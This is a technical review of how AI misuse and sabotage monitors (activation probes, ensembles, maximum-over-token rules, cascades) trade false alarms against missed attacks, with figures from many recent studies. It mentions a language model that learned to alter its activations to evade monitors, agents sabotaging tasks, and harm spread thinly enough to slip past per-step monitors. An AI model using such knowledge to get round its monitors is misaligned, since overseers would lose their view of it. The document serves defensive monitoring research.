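When the threshold was set using the new application's own traffic, the probe trained with matched examples caught the fewest attacks. An operator who can collect normal traffic from a new product may therefore do better to train the probe without matched examples, unless that traffic contains many benign inputs that look like attacks.

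Look-alikes also reduce false positives mainly for the format they imitate. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the improved probe flagged a median of 49% of them at the default threshold, down from 92% but well above the 11% for the format in its training data. All the results come from one benchmark with published attack formats, and the tests did not include attackers who adapt to the probe.

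Kramár and colleagues at Google also trained their probes on hard negatives. These were benign security questions that experts had chosen because they resembled attacks, and synthetic conversations about security that never turn malicious. The probe they selected still flagged 11.48% of the benign conversations in the test data, compared with 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. They did not publish a version trained without hard negatives, so it is unclear how many more false alarms it would have raised.

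### When testers have found only a few attacks

Early rounds of adversarial training may yield only a handful of evasive inputs, while benign examples are plentiful. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether to use all the benign examples or only as many as there are positives. They used probes that detect spam emails and dishonest answers by a language model.

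Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with 1 to 10 positive examples, probes did better on average when trained on all the benign examples than on fewer. For the five best probes, the TPR at a 1% FPR rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam emails, with 1,750 benign examples, and by 3.4 points on dishonest answers, with 340. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the larger benign set lowered that TPR by 3.1 points. A probe can fit its benign examples closely enough to do slightly worse on a different kind of traffic.

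They also used a language model to write variants of the few positives. Doubling the number of positives raised the TPR of the best probes by 10.4 points. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 reduced performance, apparently because the probes began to overfit to the style of the generated text. A misuse monitor that overfit in this way could flag benign text in the same style and miss attacks written in a different one.

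### A fixed budget turns false alarms into missed attacks

Many evaluations reset the threshold after every change to a monitor, so that the FPR on benign calibration data always equals the budget. Retraining then can't raise the reported FPR by much, even if it raises benign scores. The threshold rises with the highest benign scores, and attacks whose scores have not risen as much can fall below it.

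Suppose retraining raises every benign score in the earlier example by 0.5 and leaves plain attacks unchanged. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the FPR rises from 1% to 3.4%. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%, the same loss of separation between benign traffic and plain attacks instead reduces detection of those attacks from 95% to 88%.

Tehabsim and colleagues showed this effect across attack families in a controlled experiment. Their study covers four detectors that read a model's internal signals, four language models and twelve families of published attacks. The experiment used one detector, MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts.

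At each layer of the language model, MTK sorts the reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then computes the average rank of the *k* nearest benign references:

*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₖ)

*m*ⱼ is the number of malicious references closer than the *j*-th benign one. If none are closer, the benign references hold ranks 1 to *k* and *r* is (*k* + 1)/2. Every malicious reference that moves ahead of a benign one increases *r*. A second algorithm scores how unusual the sequence of ranks is from layer to layer. Changing the malicious references can therefore change the score of any prompt, including a benign one.

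Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious references with examples of one attack family, SAA, that the detector often missed. None of these examples appeared in the test data. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary malicious prompts. After each change they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to a false-positive budget of 5%. The table shows the TPR, averaged over three versions of the reference bank:

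| Model | SAA, original bank | SAA, with SAA references | Other families, original bank | Other families, control | Other families, with SAA references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from almost zero to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell by about 6 points. The control replacement left both figures nearly unchanged, so the drop came from the SAA examples. The pattern was the same on Vicuna. On Llama-2, the control lowered detection of the other families about as much as the SAA examples did, so the drop there probably came from changing the bank at all.

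On Mistral, detection of the other attack families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and even SAA detection fell. This can happen because MTK measures how unusual a pattern of ranks is rather than how close a prompt is to known attacks, so reference prompts that resemble an attack need not raise that attack's score.

Averaged over all twelve families, detection on Llama-3 rose only from 72% to 75%. Whether this is an improvement depends on which attacks people use. An operator facing many SAA attacks would accept the tradeoff, but attackers could switch to a family that the detector now misses more often.

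The experiment changed the reference data once, using published attacks. It did not test repeated adversarial training against an attacker who responds to each new version, and a probe with learned weights may behave differently from MTK. The experiment does show that a report of better detection at a fixed budget is incomplete without results for every other attack family.

### Language models trained to resist injection

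Developers can also train the language model itself to ignore injected instructions. Although such a model is not a monitor, it can learn similar misleading clues from its training data. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested several of these models on 61 benign passages of technical documentation containing words common in attacks, such as "bypass" and "override".

The original Llama-3 model refused none of the benign passages, while two versions trained to resist injection refused 24.6% and 70.5%. The trained versions also refused fewer of the 289 attacks in the same test, with detection falling from 82.7% to 26.7% and 37.4%. Li and Zhao report that two trained versions of Mistral refused 36.1% and 54.5% of the benign passages. Another trained model, Meta SecAlign, refused only 0.2%, so this training need not cause frequent false refusals.

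The sample has only 61 passages, so the 24.6% rate (15 passages) has a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 37%. No whole number of passages out of 61 gives 54.5% or 0.2%, so those figures must contain an error or come from a different sample. The test passages were also chosen to be difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to refusals in ordinary use.

### No direct measurement of the cost

No published study appears to have measured an activation monitor's FPR on ordinary traffic before and after several rounds of adversarial training. This is a serious gap because that comparison is the most direct way to find out whether such training makes a monitor flag more benign traffic, and how much more.

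*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) comes closest to measuring the benefit. It studied a language model that had learned to alter its own activations to evade monitors. At an FPR of 1%, the original monitors caught 4.0% of these cases, while monitors refitted on confirmed examples of evasion caught 98.6%. The paper points out that a developer who could reliably identify such examples would hardly need the monitor. Because the FPR was fixed at 1%, the result can't show how many false alarms the refitted monitors would have raised at their old thresholds.

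*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) tested a guardrail that reads a model's activations just before it starts to reply. The guardrail also protected against prompts written to evade safeguards, but it was more likely to flag harmless prompts written in a similar style. The study does not separate this effect from those of the rest of the guardrail's design.

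A comparison by Kramár and colleagues gives before-and-after false-positive rates, though for long prompts instead of deliberate evasion. They trained one attention probe only on short prompts and another on long prompts as well:

| Error | Short training data | Long prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 1.34% |
| False alarms on long ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 1.17% |
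| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| False alarms on short hard negatives | 10.07% | 7.04% |

Training probes on long prompts almost eliminated missed attacks in long prompts. False alarms fell on hard negatives but doubled on short ordinary prompts, which are the most common traffic in practice. Kramár and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each probe to minimise their weighted error. Part of the difference between probes may come from that choice or from chance.

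To test adversarial training directly, developers would need a large, fixed set of benign traffic that they never use for training. They would score it after every round, once with the original threshold and once with a threshold reset to meet the budget, and report hard negatives separately. The set has to be large because the relevant rates are low. If retraining doubled an FPR of 0.1%, a set of 10,000 prompts would produce about 20 false alarms instead of 10, and a few unusual prompts could account for the difference. With 100,000 prompts, the increase from about 100 false alarms to 200 would be easy to detect.

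## Ensembles and maximum rules: how more chances to catch an attack become more chances of a false alarm

Instead of retraining a probe, a developer can add more detectors beside it, so that an attack has to get past all of them. But each extra detector is another chance to flag a benign item. The same tradeoff arises when a single detector checks a conversation many times, or when a probe scores every token and keeps the highest score.

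### How false alarms add up

Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever at least one of *k* detectors does, and each detector has a false-positive rate of *p*. If their false alarms are independent, a benign item gets past all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

FPR of the "any" rule = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If five detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate and their false positives are independent, at least one will flag a benign item about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). Five identical detectors would all flag the same items, so the combined rate would stay at 1%. If no two detectors ever flagged the same benign item, the rates would add up to 5%. In general, the combined rate for *k* detectors, each with false-positive rate *p*, cannot exceed *kp*.

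When false-positive rates are low, the combined rate of independent detectors is almost as high as the worst case, which is the sum of their individual rates. Two rare false alarms seldom coincide by chance, so there is little overlap to reduce the total. The combined rate stays well below the sum only if the detectors raise false alarms on mostly the same inputs.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the same bounds for detectors with different false-alarm rates. The combined rate lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates. To stay within a fixed budget, the operator has to raise the individual thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides the budget by *k*, the number of detectors, and keeps the combined rate within the budget however the false alarms overlap. With five detectors and a budget of 1%, each may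 flag 0.2% of benign traffic. If the detectors are independent, the exact limit is 1 − 0.99^(1/5), or 0.201%, so the Bonferroni limit is only slightly stricter than necessary.

Lowering each detector's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.2% makes it catch fewer attacks, and a test that leaves the thresholds unchanged doesn't measure this loss. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, the best single classifier detected 46 of 49 test cases, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier didn't increase the total. The thresholds were the same throughout, so the paper describes its detection rates as upper bounds. The two extra detections may have come from a better combination or just from a higher false-positive rate.

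### Repeated checks on one conversation

If a monitor with an FPR of 0.1% per check runs 50 times during a conversation and the checks are independent, it flags 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of benign conversations. Keeping the rate per conversation at 1% would require an FPR of about 0.02% per check.

Real checks are not independent, because each one reads much of the same text as the one before. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in certain conversations, so the formula overstates the share of conversations affected, though that share can still be large. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports experiments in which one AI agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret that the second agent's operator told it to keep. A linear probe reads the second agent's activations before each of its outputs.

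Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of outputs in control episodes, in which nobody asked for the secret. If false alarms were independent, 20 checks at that rate would produce at least one alarm in about 64% of benign episodes. In the experiments, stopping the agent at any alarm would have ended most benign episodes, and adding a second check on the text did not solve the problem.

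Researchers often report false alarms per step, which understates how many long tasks will have at least one. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes that detect sabotage by AI agents and set thresholds so that 1% of harmless steps were flagged. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that gives some agents a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, the largest Qwen3.5 model took 21,720 steps in 700 episodes, or about 31 per episode. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per step would cause at least one false alarm in about 27% of harmless episodes of that length. On another benchmark, BashArena, the same model averaged 66 steps, which would raise the figure to nearly half. The true shares are probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in the same episodes. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

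Repeated checks also help detection when the harm continues for several steps. The best probe for that Qwen model flagged 73% of the steps after the sabotage began, so it would have had several chances to catch an agent that kept going. But if only one step in 50 is harmful, the other 49 checks can produce only false alarms.

Some attacks spread the harm so thinly that every step looks ordinary. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) derives a limit for this case. At any one step, a monitor's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most the total variation distance between attack and benign inputs. This distance runs from 0, when the two look exactly alike, to 1, when they never overlap. Adding up the steps gives

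detection rate ≤ sum of the FPRs + sum of the distances

When the distances are close to zero, the monitor can catch more attacks only by raising more false alarms. Checking more steps helps only if those steps contain additional evidence.

An operator can account for repeated checks by setting the threshold on whole conversations. If an alarm ends a conversation, the operator takes the highest score that each benign calibration conversation reaches at any check. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of these maxima gives an FPR of about 1% per conversation, without assuming that checks are independent. The method relies on future conversations being about as long as those in the calibration set.

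### "Any", "all" and averaged scores

An operator who requires every detector to agree before raising an alarm gets far fewer false alarms. If *k* independent detectors each have an FPR of *p*, the FPR of this "all" rule is *p*^*k*, so two detectors at 1% give 0.01%. The rule also catches fewer attacks. If two independent detectors each catch 90% of attacks, they agree on only 81% of them, and an attacker can evade the whole system by evading just one detector.

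An ensemble can use a vote as a compromise. *VSCOUT* (2026), a method for finding abnormal observations in process data, raises an alarm when at least two of its four indicators do. If the four indicators were independent and each had an FPR of 1%, that rule would have an FPR of about 0.06%. The indicators are often correlated, so *VSCOUT* supplements its approximate formula with a measurement of the combined FPR on normal data.

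In averaging, the operator applies one threshold to the mean of the detectors' scores. This keeps more information, because each score shows how close an item came to the threshold as well as which side it fell on.

These rules can be compared fairly only at the same total FPR. Consider two detectors whose benign scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One attack raises both scores by 2. Another raises one score by 3 but leaves the other unchanged. With the total FPR held at 1%, the rules catch these shares:

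| Rule | Attack that raises both scores | Attack that raises one score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 37% | 75% |
| Any detector | 49% | 67% |
| All detectors | 58% | 10% |
| Average score | 69% | 42% |

To meet the budget, each detector may flag 0.5% of benign items under the "any" rule and 10% under the "all" rule.

Averaging works best when an attack raises both detectors' scores, because random fluctuations in the two scores partly cancel out while the attack's effect does not. When only one detector responds, averaging halves the signal, and the "any" rule catches many more attacks than averaging does.

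When only one detector responds to an attack, the "any" rule does worse than that detector alone, because half the false-positive budget went to the other. But the operator usually can't know in advance which detector will respond. If half of all attacks raise only the first score and half raise only the second, either detector alone catches about 38% of them, while the "any" rule catches 67%. The "any" rule therefore protects against attacks that defeat one detector, but it catches somewhat fewer of the other attacks.

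### Why less correlated errors help

The benefit of averaging depends on whether the detectors give high scores to the same benign items. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of *ρ*, their average has a standard deviation of

√((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

If the two detectors' scores are uncorrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the threshold for a 1% FPR drops from 2.33 to 1.64. An attack that raises both scores by 2 also raises their average by 2, and 69% of such attacks exceed the threshold. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 on both benign and attack inputs, the share falls to 49%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 39%, hardly better than the 37% that one detector achieves.

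When two detectors are less correlated, a benign item that gets a high score from one by chance usually gets an ordinary score from the other, so its average stays low. The operator can therefore use a lower threshold without flagging more benign traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this benefit in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They combined their all-layer linear probe with a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, by taking a weighted average of the two logits:

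combined logit = *α* × (first logit) + (1 − *α*) × (second logit)

For comparison, they combined the same text classifier with another about a third its size. They set every threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat and measured how many attacks from human testers still succeeded.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though this costs more to run. Every system refused the same share of WildChat, so the improvement can't have come from flagging more ordinary conversations of that kind.

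The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attack exchanges less similarly than the two text classifiers did, even though all three learned from the same kind of training data. A probe reads the protected model's activations, which apparently gives it information that the text classifiers don't use.

Cunningham and colleagues chose *α* for each pair by minimising attack success on the test set, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This bias was probably small for the probe combined with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked nearly as well. The absolute gain was also small, because the probe alone let through only about 1.4% of attacks.

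A bigger uncertainty is how often the combination flags benign traffic that resembles attacks. The correlations come from attack exchanges, so they show that the detectors tend to miss different attacks, but not whether they raise false alarms on different benign requests. The probe alone flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, and no figure has been published for the combination.

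Averaging may have reduced this problem. If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a logit of 4 and the text classifier gives it −4, the average is 0. But the text classifier can cancel the probe's mistake only if it gives the question a strongly negative logit, which it might not do for chemistry questions. Anthropic's deployed system also averages the two logits, but only for exchanges that the probe passes to the text classifier.

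### The maximum over tokens is an "any" rule

If a probe scores every token and keeps the maximum, the prompt triggers an alarm whenever any token's score exceeds the threshold. Each token acts as another detector. Adding text to a prompt can never lower the maximum, so longer prompts tend to get higher scores even when all of the text is harmless.

Suppose a threshold gives a 1% FPR on prompts of 1,000 tokens. If token scores were independent, about one harmless token in 100,000 would exceed it. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would then contain about nine such tokens, so nearly every prompt of that length would trigger a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the actual FPR is lower, but it still rises with length.

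Kramár and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using ordinary coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their basic attention probe has several heads. Each head is a set of learned weights that computes its own weighted average over the tokens, and the probe adds up the results. In the maximum version, each head keeps its highest token score instead of an average. The table compares these two designs with linear probes and with two designs meant to avoid false alarms on long prompts:

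| Probe | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, weighted average | 0.0% | 3.28% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention, maximum | 43.97% | 70.49% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 3.94% |
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 8.20% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.55% | 75.41% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
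| Attention, highest ten-token average | 1.23% | 11.48% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.72% | 6.56% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 27.61% |

The multi-turn hard negatives are benign conversations about security, and the disguised attacks are requests that a language model rewrote to hide their purpose.

Switching the attention probe to the maximum rule removed almost all misses on long and disguised attacks, but it also made the probe flag 44% of long ordinary prompts and 70% of the multi-turn hard negatives. The 44% is fairly precise because it comes from 812 prompts. The multi-turn percentages all fit a set of only 61 conversations, so flagged conversations rose from 2 to 43. That increase is too large to be chance, but smaller differences in this column could be.

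A test can easily miss the extra false alarms that a maximum rule causes. On short ordinary prompts, the two linear probes had almost the same false-positive rate, 1.05% with the mean and 1.01% with the highest moving average. A developer who tested only these prompts would have seen the highest moving average miss far fewer attacks and raise no extra false alarms. On short hard negatives, however, its false-positive rate was 16.78%, compared with 11.41% for the mean, and the increase was much larger on long prompts and multi-turn conversations.

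### How much of the gain came from the threshold

Kramár and colleagues chose all of these thresholds on short ordinary prompts and short attacks. A maximum probe may therefore still be usable on long prompts despite the 44%, since an operator could raise its threshold for them.

An earlier set of results, in which misses counted for less and the thresholds were stricter, gives some idea of what would happen:

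| Error at the stricter thresholds | Attention, weighted average | Attention, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts flagged | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.00% | 3.82% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 0.00% | 24.59% |
| Long attacks missed | 92.21% | 2.16% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.56% | 41.53% |

The maximum probe still helps with long attacks. It caught nearly all of them, and its false alarms on long ordinary prompts fell from 44% to about 4%. A weighted average over hundreds of thousands of tokens evidently dilutes a short harmful passage too much for any reasonable threshold to compensate.

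Most of the maximum probe's advantage on disguised attacks disappears with stricter thresholds. With the original thresholds, its miss rate on these attacks was 39 percentage points lower than the averaging probe's, but it also flagged 1.88% of short ordinary prompts, compared with 0.3%. With the stricter thresholds, the two probes flagged similar shares of short ordinary prompts, and the advantage shrank to 6 points. So the maximum probe probably caught so many disguised attacks mainly because its threshold was effectively much lower. Part of the change could also come from the choice of training run, which may have differed between the two sets of results.

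The number of heads matters too, because each head adds another maximum to the score. In a probe trained with the maximum, doubling the heads from 10 to 20 raised false alarms on long ordinary prompts from 7.76% to 82.14%, while missed long attacks fell only from 0.4% to 0%. In the probe that keeps the highest ten-token average, the same change had little effect on false alarms, which went from 1.23% to 1.0%. Results for maximum probes varied a lot between training runs, so the exact size of the increase is unreliable.

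### Averaging before taking the maximum

The ten-token design avoids most false alarms because a single odd token has less influence on an average than on a maximum. If every token in a harmless passage scores 0.05 except one that scores 0.95, a plain maximum gives the passage 0.95, while the highest ten-token average is 0.14. If ten tokens in a row score 0.95, as they might in a harmful passage, both methods give 0.95.

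The linear probe's moving average, with *α* = 0.5, smooths much less. The latest token contributes half of the running score, so the same harmless passage reaches 0.5. If token scores are independent, this moving average reduces random variation about as much as a plain average over three tokens. This may partly explain why the linear version flagged so many more long ordinary prompts than the ten-token version. The probes also differ in other ways, and the ten-token average is weighted, so one token can still dominate it if the learned weights favour that token.

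The AlphaEvolve design came from an automated search that tried about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The final design keeps both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the prompt, and uses learned gates that can suppress a feature at tokens where it isn't relevant.

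Its results on long prompts call for some caution because the search received feedback from long-prompt data, while the other designs in the table did not. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this affected the results much, because they retrained the design before the final tests and it also did well on other datasets with a different language model. They found no statistically significant difference in overall error between it and the ten-token design.

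Both designs flag far fewer benign prompts than the maximum attention probe, but they also miss many more multi-turn and disguised attacks.

### Training a probe not to spike

Cunningham and colleagues built smoothing into the training of their probe, because a single spike is enough to cut off a harmless reply. The 16-token average that they used in training is

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

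They also changed how much each position counts in the training loss. The usual method gives every position the same weight. Theirs uses a softmax, which gives more weight to positions with higher logits:

loss = sum over *t* of *w*ₜ × *L*(*z̄*ₜ), where *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ) / (sum of e^(*z̄*) over all positions)

*L* is the ordinary loss for a harmful or harmless label. The full formula divides each logit by a constant called the temperature before taking the exponential, but the temperature is set to 1.

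Suppose a harmless exchange has 1,000 positions, and the smoothed logit is −4 at all but one, where it is 4 and would cause a false alarm. With equal weights, the loss is about 0.02, so training does little to remove the spike. With softmax weights, that one position gets about 75% of the total weight and the loss rises to 3.0, so training pushes strongly against the spike.

The weighting also helps with harmful exchanges that begin innocently. The label applies to the whole exchange, so equal weights would train the probe to raise its score during the harmless opening. Many harmless exchanges begin the same way, so the probe would end up scoring all such openings near 50%. Softmax weights give low-scoring positions almost no influence, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harmful part arrives.

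Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting with every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither change let the most attacks through, each change helped, and using both worked best. Fewer spikes in harmless exchanges allow a lower threshold at the same refusal rate, and the lower threshold catches more attacks.

Too much smoothing made results worse. The best window was about 16 tokens, probably because a longer one dilutes short harmful passages. Training the probe directly on its running maximum matches how the monitor works in use, but it did less well, perhaps because the probe can then learn only from the single highest-scoring position at each training step.

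### When an ensemble improves the trade-off

Adding a second detector can't improve the trade-off if it ranks all items in the same order as the first. Under the "any" rule, the system then flags everything above the lower of the two thresholds, measured on the first detector's scale. The operator could get the same result by using that threshold on the first detector alone, so the ensemble stays on the first detector's ROC curve.

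Real detectors rarely agree completely, but the new one may still add very little. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares monitors for AI agents on 762 requests unlike those in the training data. One monitor uses activations, another uses only information that is observable without them, and a third uses both. These are the results for false-positive budgets of 5% and 10%:

| Monitor | TPR at 5% budget | Realised FPR | TPR at 10% budget | Realised FPR |
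|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable information | 62.3% | 3.3% | 74.0% | 10.5% |
| Activations | 70.7% | 1.8% | 76.6% | 6.4% |
| Both | 70.7% | 2.1% | 77.4% | 7.2% |

The realised FPR is the share of benign requests that each monitor flagged. At the 5% budget, the combined monitor caught 8 percentage points more attacks than the one without activations, but the activation monitor alone caught just as many with slightly fewer false alarms. At 10%, the combined monitor caught less than 1 point more than the activation monitor and again flagged more benign requests. An ensemble has to be compared with its best member, because almost any addition looks useful when compared with the weakest.

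The best way to combine information can also depend on the monitored model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained six linear probes, each on a different layer, and averaged their scores. They also trained a monitor called EFC, which read the same six layers together and covered many tokens instead of one. At a 1% FPR per step on SHADE-Arena, the averaged probes flagged 16.4% of sabotage steps by Kimi K3, compared with 64.5% for EFC. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the averaged probes did better, flagging 45.6% compared with 29.1% for EFC. A developer who had tested only one of these models would have chosen the worse monitor for the other.

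A developer can test whether an ensemble is worth having by comparing it with its best member, with both thresholds set to give the same total FPR on the same benign traffic. That total has to include false positives from every detector and every repeated check. If the ensemble still catches more attacks, it is better at that operating point. If its advantage disappears, the extra detections came from flagging more benign traffic, and lowering the best member's threshold would have been simpler.

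The FPR needs to be measured separately on long prompts and hard negatives, because the linear probes on Gemini show that matching it on one kind of traffic is not enough. The test also needs varied attacks, since an "any" rule is most useful when different detectors catch different attacks. If one detector already responds to every attack in the test, the "any" rule can seem to use up the false-positive budget for no benefit, even if it would help against an attacker who learned to evade that detector.

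## Cascades: when a false alarm costs a second check instead of a refusal

Under an "any" rule, a false alarm from one detector is enough to refuse a request. A cascade runs the detectors in sequence instead. A lightweight first stage, often a probe, scores all traffic and passes suspicious items to a second stage that uses more compute. A false alarm in the first stage then triggers a second check, which the user may never notice.

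### What the second check changes

The escalation rate is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. It sets the average cost:

cost per item = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

Because harm is rare, almost all escalated items are benign, and the escalation rate is nearly the same as the first stage's FPR. If the second stage makes the final decision alone, the FPR that users experience is

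final FPR = first-stage FPR × chance that the second stage also flags a benign item already flagged

Suppose a probe flags 5% of benign traffic and the second stage clears 99% of those items. The final FPR is 0.05%. A service with 10 million exchanges a day would run about 500,000 second checks and wrongly refuse about 5,000 exchanges.

The final TPR is a similar product, so the second stage can't recover an attack that the first stage misses. Kisielewicz and colleagues put a set of firewall rules in front of a better classifier for web requests. Although the rules forwarded as much as 20% of benign traffic, the cascade caught only 73% of recent exploits, compared with 98% for the classifier alone.

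A second check also makes much weaker evidence worth acting on. In the earlier single-stage example, a miss was 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and a score had to be about 100 times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones to justify a refusal. Escalating an item, by contrast, is worthwhile when

*p* × second-stage TPR × cost of a miss > cost of a second check + (1 − *p*) × second-stage FPR × cost of a false alarm

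*p* is again the probability that the exchange is harmful, and both rates apply to escalated items. Suppose the second stage flags 90% of harmful items and 1% of benign ones, and a check has a thousandth of the cost of a wrong refusal. Escalation is then justified when the score is only about 1.2 times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones. A first stage can therefore sensibly flag 5% or 10% of benign traffic, although a monitor that refuses requests directly can't.

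Even a topic filter can be good enough for the first tier of a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) notes that in OpenAI's system for GPT-5, this tier only checks whether the content is related to biology.

### When both stages flag the same benign items

The second factor in the final FPR is a conditional chance, and it can be much higher than the second stage's FPR on ordinary traffic. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the FPRs of the two stages when each runs on all traffic, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their yes-or-no decisions on benign items. Then

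final FPR = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With a first stage at 5% and a second stage at 1%, the results are:

| Correlation | Escalated benign items refused | Final FPR | Wrong refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 0.27% | 27,000 |
| 0.2 | 9.7% | 0.48% | 48,000 |
| 0.44 | 20% | 1% | 100,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the wrong refusals by more than five. At 0.44, the highest value possible with these two rates, the first stage escalates every benign item that the second would flag, so the cascade saves computation but prevents none of the second stage's false alarms.

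Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, make the same point about scorers in automated security testing. A cascade multiplies the likelihood ratios of its two stages, but they say it becomes equivalent to a single stage once the stages' errors correlate. That overstates the effect of partial correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the cascade in the table still refuses only about a quarter as many benign items as the second stage would alone.

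### A doubled bill with almost the same refusals

Suppose the operator hardens this cascade by lowering the probe's threshold until it escalates 10% of benign traffic instead of 5%. With the normal distributions from the earlier example, the share of disguised attacks that reach the second stage rises from 44% to 59%. If the second stage flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 53% of disguised attacks instead of 40%.

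Second checks double from 500,000 to a million a day. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent each, they cost $1,000 a day instead of $500.

Wrong refusals need not double when escalations do. The newly escalated items had lower probe scores than the old ones, and most are probably ordinary text that the second stage clears easily. If it flags 0.02% of them, wrong refusals rise by 100, from 5,000 to 5,100. The final FPR rises only from 0.05% to 0.051%, because the share of escalated benign items that the second stage flags falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

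If all 100 harmful exchanges in a day were disguised, the lower threshold would catch about 13 more. Each additional catch would require roughly 38,000 extra checks and cause roughly 8 extra wrong refusals. In the single-stage version of this example, each additional catch came with about 41,000 false alarms, and each alarm reached a user as a refusal.

The outcome is much worse if the new escalations are as hard for the second stage as the old ones. At the same 1% rate, wrong refusals would double to 10,000, and counting escalations alone would not reveal the increase. This could happen if developers trained both stages on the same attacks and both learned the same misleading clue, such as an unusual format.

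### Anthropic's production system

In Anthropic's cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe is the first stage and a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 is the second.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system in a shadow deployment, running it on live traffic without letting it affect users. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. That is about 110 escalations per refusal. At that escalation rate, the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day would run about 550,000 second checks daily.

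Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so if harmful queries are very rare, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

The paper compares this system with three predecessors: separate classifiers for prompts and replies, a single exchange classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, and a cascade of two text classifiers. To measure robustness, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks by paid testers that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

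| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage text cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

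#### Compute

The formula for compute per item closely predicts the reported savings. In the text cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average item therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of a second-stage check, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. Replacing the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalating 5.5% of traffic lowers the figure to 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the reported reduction of about eightfold.

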